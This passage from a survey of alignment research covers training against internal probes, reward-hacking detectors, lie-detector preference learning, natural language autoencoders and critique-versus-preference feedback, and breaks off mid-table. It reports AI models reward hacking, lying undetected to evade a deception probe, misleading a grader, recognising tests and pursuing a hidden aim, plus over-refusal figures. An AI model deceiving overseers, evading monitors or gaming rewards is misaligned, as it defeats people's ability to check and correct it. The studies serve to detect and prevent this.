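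Riché and colleagues therefore used training data that contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one of their nine set-ups, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over all nine set-ups, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs between the two traits than CAFT or a KL penalty. But the uncertainty was large, and the ranking varied between set-ups.

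Inoculation prompting did badly when the model couldn't or wouldn't show the trait on request, as with hate speech. Preventative steering worked in two of three such cases. Inoculation prompting can also leave a hidden trait that returns when a prompt resembles the original request, even if that prompt forbids the behaviour.

The group's own method replaces the prompt or vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The group trains the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freezes it while the model learns the task, and then discards it. This method suppressed the trait in all three difficult cases and left fewer hidden triggers than prompting. However, its simplest version retained less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did.

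### Penalising changes in selected features

Developers can also write a loss directly on the activations. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, push a model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions while keeping those on harmless text close to where they were. LDIFS, another method from 2024, which Kaczér and colleagues also tested, adds the penalty

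λ‖h − h₀‖²

where h₀ contains the original model's activations on the same text. It discourages every change in the selected layers, useful or not.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise only a few features, and only in one direction. They compared a normal model with a misaligned one and looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed. They then kept features that caused misbehaviour when they strengthened them in the normal model and reduced it when they reversed them in the misaligned one. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

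λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its current activity and z₀ its activity in the original model. If z₀ is 0.5, a rise to 0.8 costs 0.09λ, while a fall to 0.3 costs nothing. For features that protect against misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead.

The pair fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad advice or faulty code in six domains, while penalising 20 features they had found using only financial advice. On average, misalignment on unrelated questions fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. Inoculation prompting, preventative steering and a KL penalty all gave worse trade-offs in the same tests. Penalising random features instead worked much less well.

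Misalignment gradually returned after several passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the layer still carried the harmful signal. A new search found other features in that layer that could also produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. Penalising a fixed list of features may therefore do more to delay unwanted learning than to prevent it.

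### Using a probe's alarm to repair the task

The methods so far change how a model learns from a given dataset or reward. Developers can also use a probe to find faults in the task itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended, such as by finding the answer key. Across three leading open models and three common tests of AI agents, the company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. These rates depend on a broad definition, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem independently.

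The company found a direction in the activations that accompanies this behaviour by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To interpret it, they searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most. One passage described computer makers designing processors to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the direction represents something more general than a coding trick. Probes for this signal also detected cases that language models had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

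Goodfire proposes using the alarms to pause a run while a hack is in progress. It also proposes looking for tasks that trigger many alarms, since these may be broken or impossible to solve honestly. For example, if a coding task has a test that no correct program can pass, tampering with the test may be the only way to earn a reward. Fixing the test removes the reason to cheat, while penalizing the cheating would leave the model with a task it can't do.

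Developers can pause a run in time only if a probe detects the hack before the model finishes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* combines sparse autoencoders with linear classifiers to estimate reward hacking at every token. Goodfire was still studying whether pausing runs and repairing tasks would reduce reward hacking. Neither use directly rewards the policy for a low probe score. But if developers stop only the hacks that the probe detects, the ones it misses still earn rewards.

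Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to use detected hacks to remove undetected ones. When a monitor flags an attempted hack, their method confines the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these weights could prevent even hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. In principle, the method could also use a probe to flag hacks.

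## Does training on an internal signal change the behaviour or only the signal?

A falling score on a deception probe can't show whether training has made a policy more honest or only better at evading the probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025) could tell the two apart in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* because they built a dataset in which the truth was always known.

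### A lie detector for the labellers

The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains some background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a log shows that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

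Cundy and Gleave imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answers because they don't notice the lie. Expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them, but the developer can't afford to have them check everything. The procedure is as follows:

1. Expensive labellers mark 5% of the examples. Developers use these to train a linear probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the end of each answer.
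2. The probe scores the answers used for preference training. An expensive labeller reviews any answer it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
3. A reward model learns from the resulting preferences, and GRPO trains a policy against it. Alternatively, DPO trains a policy on the preferences directly.

The labellers' choices were simulated with a formula. It gave a reward of 2 to a lie that the probe missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that the probe caught, and the Bradley-Terry model turned these rewards into choices. A simulated labeller therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. With the stated rewards, the probability of preferring a detected lie to the truth is σ(−1 − 1), or 12%. The paper gives 5%, which would fit a reward of about −2 for a detected lie.

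The probe affects training only through the labels. It also takes the original Llama model's activations as input, even when it scores the trained policy's answers. The policy can therefore lower its probe score only by changing the words in its answers, as with the frozen copy in *Features as Rewards*.

### Why lying can pay when the probe catches most lies

If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

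t · (−1) + (1 − t) · 2 = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns a higher average reward only if 2 − 3t > 1, or t < 1/3. If a detected lie earned −2 instead, the threshold would be 1/4.

A developer might want such a probe because it can catch more lies with the same number of expensive labels. Suppose that a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies. Labellers would have to read about 3,000 answers to find 300 lies, enough to train a probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. They would then read another 15,000 answers flagged by the probe, and the average reward for a lie would be −0.4. If they checked 18,000 answers at random instead, they would catch only 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55.

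But the average reward for a lie is a poor guide to what a policy learns, because the mixture of lies can change during training. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose a group of eight contains four truthful answers, three detected lies and one undetected lie. The probe has caught 75% of the lies, and the average lie earns −0.25. The undetected lie has the highest advantage, at about +1.46, compared with +0.56 for each truthful answer and −1.24 for each detected lie, so training reinforces it more strongly than any truthful answer. As the policy produces more lies of that kind, the share that the probe catches falls, and the original value of t no longer applies.

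With these rewards, the policy with the highest reward always tells undetected lies if any exist. Whether training reaches that policy depends on how easily the model can find those lies and how much it is penalised for moving towards them.

### What made the policies honest

GRPO policies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the probe caught less than roughly 70% of lies, and were mostly honest when it caught more than 90%. The 70% threshold is far above the break-even detection rate of one third, though the paper's figures for it range from about 60% to 75%. The table shows three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely on 100 test prompts.

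| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A more accurate probe helps partly because it leaves the reward model few undetected lies to learn from. The policy can exploit a weakness in the probe only if the reward model has learned it. The preference data contains 58,500 pairs. If the probe misses 43% of lies, about 25,000 pairs contain an undetected lie, enough for the reward model to learn what such lies have in common. If the probe misses 5%, fewer than 3,000 pairs do.

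This kind of honesty could disappear with a better reward model. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences. The policies generally became more deceptive at a given detection rate, and the probe had to be more accurate to keep them honest. About a quarter of answers were deceptive when the probe caught 88% of lies, and about 90% were deceptive when it caught 70%.

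The weight of the KL penalty, β, also mattered. If the penalty is the only constraint, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an undetected lie against the truth by e^(1/β), since the lie earns one point more. Suppose the starting model tells such a lie once in a million answers and otherwise tells the truth. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the best policy lies about 2% of the time. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and it lies more than 99% of the time. The real experiment used a learned reward with a different scale, but its results were also sensitive to β. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, policies told undetected lies in about 90% of answers when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a probe that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

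DPO policies stayed below 25% deception at realistic detection rates, and changing β had no significant effect on them. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of answers per prompt, so the policy can't try out lies and repeat those that score well. It seems to have learned mainly how often labellers prefer lies overall. With a probe that catches 82% of lies, the stated rewards imply that labellers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, or 17% if they choose detected lies 5% of the time. The DPO policy in the table lied in 15% of its answers. The original Llama model lied in 22%, mostly where the background facts included someone forcing it to lie or where the lie was harmless.

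These conditions may be hard to meet in practice. DPO usually produces weaker models than methods that sample new answers, and teams training reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty. Probes do seem to work better on larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Cundy and Gleave trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

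False alarms may also lead to deception. In a cheaper version of the procedure, developers treated every flagged answer as a lie without asking an expensive labeller. With a probe that caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, this would save 48,600 expensive labels. The policies were mostly honest when the probe caught 80% to 90% of lies, but in preliminary results deception rose again above 90%, where the probe also flagged many honest answers. This may be because punishing honest answers gives the reward model information about the probe's mistakes, which a policy can exploit.

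### Did the signal survive?

The policy that lied in 93% of its answers almost completely evaded the probe at the cutoff used in training. But many of its lies still scored much higher than honest answers, so training had not removed all the information from the probe's score. A lower cutoff would have caught those lies, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

That remaining information is more useful when the policy lies often. Suppose a lower cutoff catches 80% of lies and flags 10% of honest answers. If 93% of answers are lies, about 99% of the flagged answers are lies. If 15% are lies, as with the DPO policy, the figure is about 59%. A badly deceptive policy would therefore be easy to identify, although many of the answers flagged for a mostly honest policy would be false alarms.

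Cundy and Gleave compare their result with earlier work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning also taught it to evade the monitor. Both results show that the signal can improve without the behaviour improving, but the honest GRPO policies show that the two can improve together.

The lie-detector study used one dataset, replaced real labellers with a fixed formula, and defined lying narrowly as contradicting the background facts. The policies also started from a model already trained to be honest. Training and test examples came from the same source, whereas a developer might need to use a probe on lies unlike those it was trained on. The exact turning points probably won't carry over to other settings. The paper recommends using probes that catch more than 90% of lies, avoiding methods that explore, keeping a strong KL penalty,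 and holding other monitors out of training as a check.

### The case for keeping internals out of training

Some researchers would go further and reserve all readings of a model's internals for checking it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Good behaviour doesn't prove that a model has good aims, because a model may behave well only when it expects someone to check.
2. Activations can contain evidence about its aims that its answers and written reasoning lack.
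3. A check is informative only if a bad model is more likely to fail it than a good one. Training a model to pass weakens that difference.
4. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the internals. If they train on the internals as well, they have nothing further back to check.
5. Commercial developers will adopt a technique that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it does harm.

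Developers should therefore keep a model's internals as a held-out check, and research on training with them is risky because it makes such training more likely.

A hypothetical example illustrates the third premise. If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a held-out probe flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones, then 10 deceptive and 855 honest models pass. Only 1.2% of the models that pass are deceptive.

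Now suppose developers train all 1,000 models against the probe, and 90% of any deceptive models that remain learn to pass. If training makes none of the deceptive models honest, 90 deceptive and 855 honest models pass, so 9.5% of the passing models are deceptive. If training makes 80 of the 100 honest, 18 deceptive and 931 honest models pass, and the figure is 1.9%. About 95% of all models pass in both cases, so developers can't tell from the probe's results which case they are in.

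In the second case, training leaves 20 deceptive models out of 1,000 instead of 100. That may still be worth losing one check, especially if developers have another that works.

### Does training on one probe spoil the others?

Defenders of this research mainly dispute the fourth premise. "Internals" covers many tools. If training breaks a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or a probe for a different concept may still work. So may an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers could then train on one tool's output and check the model with another.

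Ordinary reward models, which work much like probes, provide some support for this view. Developers have long trained policies against them without other tools obviously failing. But this precedent is only partly reassuring, because most reward models measure which answers people prefer, while training against a deception probe rewards a policy much more directly for hiding deception.

Defenders also point out that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers already accept this risk when they train on answers, and it isn't obvious why they shouldn't also train on internals. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reason or only because it thought someone was watching. Critics reply that internals are special because they are the last check, however good the measure is.

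The purpose of the training probably matters too. Using a probe to discourage clumsy code or help a model adapt to a user's language puts little pressure on the model to hide anything an auditor would look for. Training against a deception probe is riskier. Training against a reward-hacking probe falls somewhere in between, because teaching a model to hide one form of cheating could make other deception harder to detect.

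The result also depends on whether the policy can score well without defeating the probe. If it can do so by completing the task honestly, the probe only has to make cheating harder than honesty. Otherwise, the probe has to withstand every way of evading it that training produces. This is one reason to be more hopeful about methods that guide what a model learns from its data, such as CAFT, than about penalties for behaviour that otherwise earns more reward. Cundy and Gleave's set-up was a hard test in this respect, because an undetected lie always earned more reward than the truth.

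### Frozen and retrained probes

A probe may stop working because the policy's activations have changed, even if they still contain the information the probe was trained to detect. Developers could then fit a new probe, and could keep refitting it throughout training, perhaps every hundred steps, so that the activations never change much between fits. Regular refitting would probably make the reward more effective, but it may also be more dangerous.

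If the probe stays frozen during training, a policy can evade it by avoiding one fixed pattern. Developers may then find that a new probe, fitted after training, still detects deception easily. If developers keep retraining the probe as the policy trains, avoiding the current pattern works only until the next update. For a policy that continues to deceive, training then most rewards representing deception in a form that no probe of that type can detect.

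The risk of making deception undetectable adds up over repeated retraining. If each update had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance over 20 updates would be about 64%. Nobody knows the real figure, and the updates wouldn't be independent. Any single update may still be worth the risk if the first one was, since a policy that has escaped one linear probe may well remain detectable by another.

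Researchers also disagree about whether using a probe's output as a reward is safer than training on a gradient through the probe. A gradient should defeat the probe faster but might make only that probe unreliable, whereas a policy that learns by trial and error might learn representations that evade many probes at once. Cundy and Gleave's experiment shows that a policy can evade a probe without receiving a gradient through it or even a direct reward from it. But the probe read a frozen model, so the experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show what happens to a policy's own representations when the probe reads them during training.

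### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Critics fear that developers will train a model against a probe to stop reward hacking, see the probe flag fewer cases and assume the hacking has stopped. They argue that the developer should first show, with a check that wasn't used in training, that the model hasn't just learned to hide the hacking from the probe. In their view, companies usually put the burden of proof on others, using a method until someone else shows that it causes harm.

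Defenders agree that someone has to run these tests, and they see this as a reason to do the research now. Once a method is published, outside researchers can test whether it causes concealment, even if its inventors don't. They argue that if the work were banned, no one would know which auditing tools still work after this kind of training. They also think anyone claiming that a method is harmful should show either that it failed at its purpose or that it broke a tool auditors need.

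The two sides also differ on how soon this will matter. Some researchers expect large companies' complicated training software to discourage them from adding probes. Others think an engineer could add them in a few days. The low cost of the probes in *Features as Rewards* supports the second view, though that experiment used a 12-billion-parameter model, not a frontier system.

Bottman and Oblomkov's probe became badly miscalibrated during training that never used it, so auditors need to retest even held-out tools on the finished model.

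### An auditing tool that puts activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are an example of what auditors might lose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns one list of activations h into a written explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises

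‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

An explanation that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative reconstruction error as its reward, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The model under study stays frozen, so this training doesn't teach it to hide anything.

The group measures success as one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activations. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Initial training on summaries of text brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Unlike a probe, the tool doesn't need labelled examples of the property an auditor is looking for.

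It has already helped with audits of Anthropic's models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had assumed the user was a foreign speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Developers can repair such data without penalising any internal signal. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule during a training task, and the explanations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output did not mention.

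The explanations also suggest that models recognise tests more often than their answers show. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the explanations showed signs that the model believed it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's chat service. Researchers can't directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered them away from it. They use the measure to compare tests and don't take 26% as the true rate.

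A harder experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. An AI auditor had to identify this aim without seeing the training data. It succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Individual explanations are often wrong. They sometimes mention phrases or people that don't appear in the text, and similar errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. The group found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. They use the tool mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

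For now, natural language autoencoders need too much compute to be practical as a reward. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run on every token during a full-scale reinforcement learning run. Anthropic plans to include the tool in future audits and is working to reduce the compute it needs. If it succeeds, developers will have to decide whether to keep the tool out of training. It is unclear whether the tool would still work on a model trained against a simpler probe.

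### What laboratories have said

As of early December 2026, no leading lab appears to have publicly committed to training on internals or to avoiding it. The labs' public statements are mostly about monitoring and investigation.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One aim is to inspect activations to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment. This is becoming more urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will rely more on internals to check models, which strengthens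 the case for protecting those internals.

Monitoring training with a probe can make the probe a weaker check even if it never enters the reward. Suppose developers restart training whenever the probe raises an alarm, and a deceptive model has a 10% chance of passing. If every run produces a deceptive model, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. Fixing the cause of an alarm before restarting would lower this risk, and so would adding a second check that doesn't influence which run the developers keep.

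In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. This approach allows training on internals if experiments support it, but doesn't commit the team to doing so.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire became public in November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire that summer while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Investigating an incident doesn't require training on a model's internals, but Goodfire also presents its understanding of those internals as a way to steer what models learn. A laboratory that bought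 the company would therefore acquire expertise in both investigation and training.

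## Do these richer signals improve alignment more than preference labels do?

The answer depends on which results count, because a model can get better at mathematics without becoming more honest. Task scores measure skill, such as solving a problem or fixing a program. Alignment outcomes measure whether a model says what it internally represents as true, refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones, contradicts users who are wrong, and completes tasks without cheating. The two overlap, since a model that makes fewer false claims may have become more open about its doubts or may know more.

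Most experiments with critiques measure task scores. Researchers tested Critique Fine-Tuning, CTRL and SDPO mainly on mathematics, programming or science. Text feedback brought its largest gains on puzzles. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* finds that the literature on verbal feedback is mostly in coding, scientific discovery, robotics, mathematics, medicine and education. Newer work such as *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) also uses critiques to improve reasoning. Constitutional AI is the best-known exception, but it needed preference labels to reach its best results. Research on activations, by contrast, mostly targets false claims, lies, flattery and emergent misalignment.

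Direct comparisons with preference training on alignment outcomes are few. They don't show a general advantage for either critiques or activations.

### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether critiques reduce flattery more than preference labels do, a developer should train the same model with each method, using the same prompts and the same total computation, including the computation used to write and judge answers. The same judge should write the critiques and choose the labels, because otherwise the result could be due to a better judge. The final grader should have played no part in training.

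A placebo also helps separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of training itself. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO to train two small models to disagree with users who held wrong opinions. It trained other copies on the same prompts for the same number of updates, but randomly shuffled the preferred and rejected answers. Any change that appears in both versions doesn't depend on the preferences. For critiques, the equivalent placebo would be a critique of some other answer.

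The test also has to measure what the feedback was meant to improve. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* warns that general win rates often miss such improvements. For example, a critique of unsupported claims could make answers more honest without making judges like them more.

### The stronger-teacher objection

AI feedback often comes from a model stronger than the learner. The learner may then improve only because it has absorbed some of the stronger model's knowledge, which it could have acquired more simply by imitating that model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tested this on a recipe common at the time, which fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers and then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences.

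The group used 10% of the prompts for the first stage and 90% for the second. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference stage. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers.

Training on GPT-4's preferences clearly improved most of the models that had first imitated GPT-3.5, by more than 10 percentage points in some cases. But imitating GPT-4, with no preference training, worked as well or better for every base model. Preference training added little or nothing to models that had already imitated GPT-4. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

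Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem with 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers can only move it towards the best of them, while imitating the teacher brings it close to the teacher's level. Preference feedback could still take a student further than imitation if some of its own answers were better than the teacher's.

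The experiment measured instruction following, and Sharma and colleagues left open whether AI feedback helps more with safety. But the objection is stronger for critiques than for labels, because a critique can contain the judge's whole solution, while a label conveys at most one bit of information. This is a concern for the experiments by Song and colleagues, whose critic was about 30 times the size of the learner. The natural baseline in such cases is the same learner trained on the critic's own answers, which Critique Fine-Tuning outperformed in mathematics.

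Transferred knowledge helps developers who have access to a stronger model, but it can't help align the strongest models, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

Self-distillation partly avoids this problem. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) had each model write its own answers, then trained it to match a frozen copy of itself that had safety guidance in its prompt. With the same training data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than learning from an outside teacher or from answers the model had written in advance. The largest gain was 8.85 points, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, the guidance wasn't a critique of a particular answer, and these baselines used imitation, not preference training.

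### When the grader also supplied the feedback

In *Features as Rewards*, Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers. Using the same model for both can make a method look better than it is, because training never corrects the errors that the grader misses.

Suppose two training methods each produce a model that makes 20 false claims in 100 answers, and the grader misses every wrong date. The first model was trained on this grader's feedback, which didn't penalize wrong dates, and 15 of its 20 errors are wrong dates. The second was trained on feedback from a different source, and only 5 of its errors are wrong dates. The grader would report 5 false claims for the first model and 15 for the second, although the two are equally inaccurate.

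The direction of a judge's bias isn't always obvious. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied the preferences and also judged the results, which should have favoured the preference pipeline. But model judges also tend to rate their own answers higher, which would have favoured the models that imitated GPT-4. An independent judge would have avoided both problems.

### Does the best feedback depend on the model's uncertainty?

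Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed choosing the kind of feedback according to how uncertain the model is. Their rule assigns critiques to the third of prompts with the lowest uncertainty, revisions to the middle third and preference labels to the highest third. They measured uncertainty by the perplexity of the model's answer, which in its usual form is

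perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token in its answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. If it gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

The group trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on feedback from GPT-3.5. The 30,000 prompts were equal parts questions, conversations and posts to summarise. For critiques, GPT-3.5 suggested improvements and Vicuna rewrote its own answer. For revisions, GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer. For preferences, GPT-3.5 chose between two of Vicuna's answers. The group turned all three kinds of feedback into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Vicuna was never trained on the text of the critiques, so the experiment compares three ways of making preference pairs.

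The rule came from a pilot study of 500 prompts. For each pair, the group calculated

information gain = H(p) − H(p*)

Here p is the probability that the original model favours the better of two answers, p* is that probability after a reward model's scores reweight the answers, and H is entropy. If the model finds both answers equally likely, p is 0.5 and H(p) is 1 bit. If the reward raises the probability to 0.88, the entropy falls to 0.53 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Critiques gave the highest gain on the prompts with the lowest uncertainty, but only by a small margin.

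The table shows the average results with DPO.

| Feedback | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 3.68 | 0.689 |
| Revisions only | 3.60 | 0.694 |
| Preferences only | 3.78 | 0.798 |
| Random mixture | 3.69 | 0.724 |
| Mixture chosen by the rule | 4.16 | 1.010 |

Preference labels alone did better than critiques alone with both DPO and PPO. With DPO, this lead came from summaries. On questions, GPT-4 rated the model trained on critiques slightly higher, at 3.83 to 3.70. The model trained on the mixture chosen by the rule did best overall. Human evaluators also preferred its answers to those of the preference-only model, by 51% to 19%, with the rest tied.

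It is less clear that uncertainty explains the rule's success. Summaries made up 92% of the high-uncertainty group and almost none of the low-uncertainty group, so the rule mostly assigned preference labels to summaries. To test this, the researchers chose feedback according to uncertainty within each task. The reward score was 0.847, better than the random mixture, which suggests that uncertainty does matter. But when they used a single kind of feedback for each task, matched to the task's average uncertainty, the score was 0.872, so differences between tasks seem to matter at least as much as differences between prompts within a task.

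The reward model that produced these scores also helped set the rule. The experiment is good evidence that mixing kinds of feedback can help, but weaker evidence that uncertainty should decide the mixture. It doesn't measure honesty or safety separately from general quality.

### Critiques against preference training on safety

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) directly compared training on critiques with DPO. The starting model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It first learned from 500 examples to write a draft, a reflection on the draft's faults, and a revision. It was then trained with GRPO, using rewards based on a rubric of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with the starting model as the judge. The DPO baseline used the same 1,600 harmful prompts, with answers from Meta's safety-trained Llama as the preferred responses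 and answers from the starting model as the rejected ones.

| Measure | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, six safety tests | 34.9% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, HarmBench | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

QA-LIGN was safer than DPO after the same number of steps, but DPO caught up or overtook it after 800 steps. Comparing the methods by steps also favours QA-LIGN, because each of its updates required about 13,000 queries to the judge by the paper's formula, while DPO needed none during training. QA-LIGN's low rate of false refusals is more promising, but it was measured on only 200 prompts, and the difference from the shorter DPO run is about eight prompts.

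Learning to write critiques did not by itself reduce the success rate of direct harmful requests, which was 80% before any training and 85% after the first 500 examples. Most of the benefit came from the reinforcement learning that followed, so the experiment can't separate the value of critiques from that of a detailed rubric.

The reward also has an odd side effect. If R₁ is the draft's score and R₂ the revision's, and the revision is better, the total reward is

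R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁) = 11R₂ − 9R₁

The policy therefore gets a higher reward if it writes a worse draft. If the revision scores 0.8, the total reward is 4.3 with a decent draft that scores 0.5, and 17.8 with a terrible one that scores −1. The drafts remained harmful after training, and the safety tests graded only the revisions. Dineen and colleagues expect longer training to improve the drafts, but the formula rewards bad ones. Honesty was one of the rubric's three principles, but the evaluation covered only safety, refusals and general abilities.

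*REFLECTOR* (2026) reports larger improvements from a similar approach, in which a model learns to reflect step by step as it answers. On one type of indirect jailbreak, the share of attacks that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted rose from 10% to 92%. The baselines include DPO, but it was trained on standard datasets, so the data may explain some of the difference between the two methods.

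Other studies show side effects of training on critiques but don't compare it with preference training alone. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated Constitutional AI with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using DPO for the preference stage. The success rate of attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but so did the model's average score on a conversation test, from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model sometimes repeated polite closing lines over and over. Zhang traced this to the revised answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate.

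Small models can also criticise too much. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), they flagged and rewrote harmless answers until the researchers listed the harmful categories and told the models to refuse only if necessary.

Preference training can cause excessive refusal too. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model that had already learned to reason about safety policies. Safe responses to prompts from real chats rose from 86% to 94%, but the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 92% to 81%. A simpler method of selecting preference pairs raised safety to 100% but reduced the share of harmless prompts answered to 52%. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so comparisons of safety methods need both figures.

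### Matching activations instead of comparing answers

The best-controlled comparison uses activations. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) paired each plain prompt with an altered version that might make the model respond badly, such as a multiple-choice question that mentions the user likes a wrong answer. If the model responds well to the plain prompt, that response shows how it should treat the altered one.

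The group compared three ways of using this information:

- Activation consistency training makes the activations on the altered prompt match those on the plain prompt. It minimises the average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖² over all layers and over the closing tokens that the two prompts share, where h₀ comes from the starting model.
- DPO takes the model's answer to the plain prompt as preferred and its answer to the altered prompt as rejected.
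- Imitation fine-tunes the model to give its plain-prompt answer when it sees the altered prompt.

All three methods start from the same models, use the same kinds of prompts, and get feedback from the model itself rather than a stronger teacher. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table averages the results over four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | Before training | DPO | Matching activations | Imitation |
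|---|---|---|---|---|
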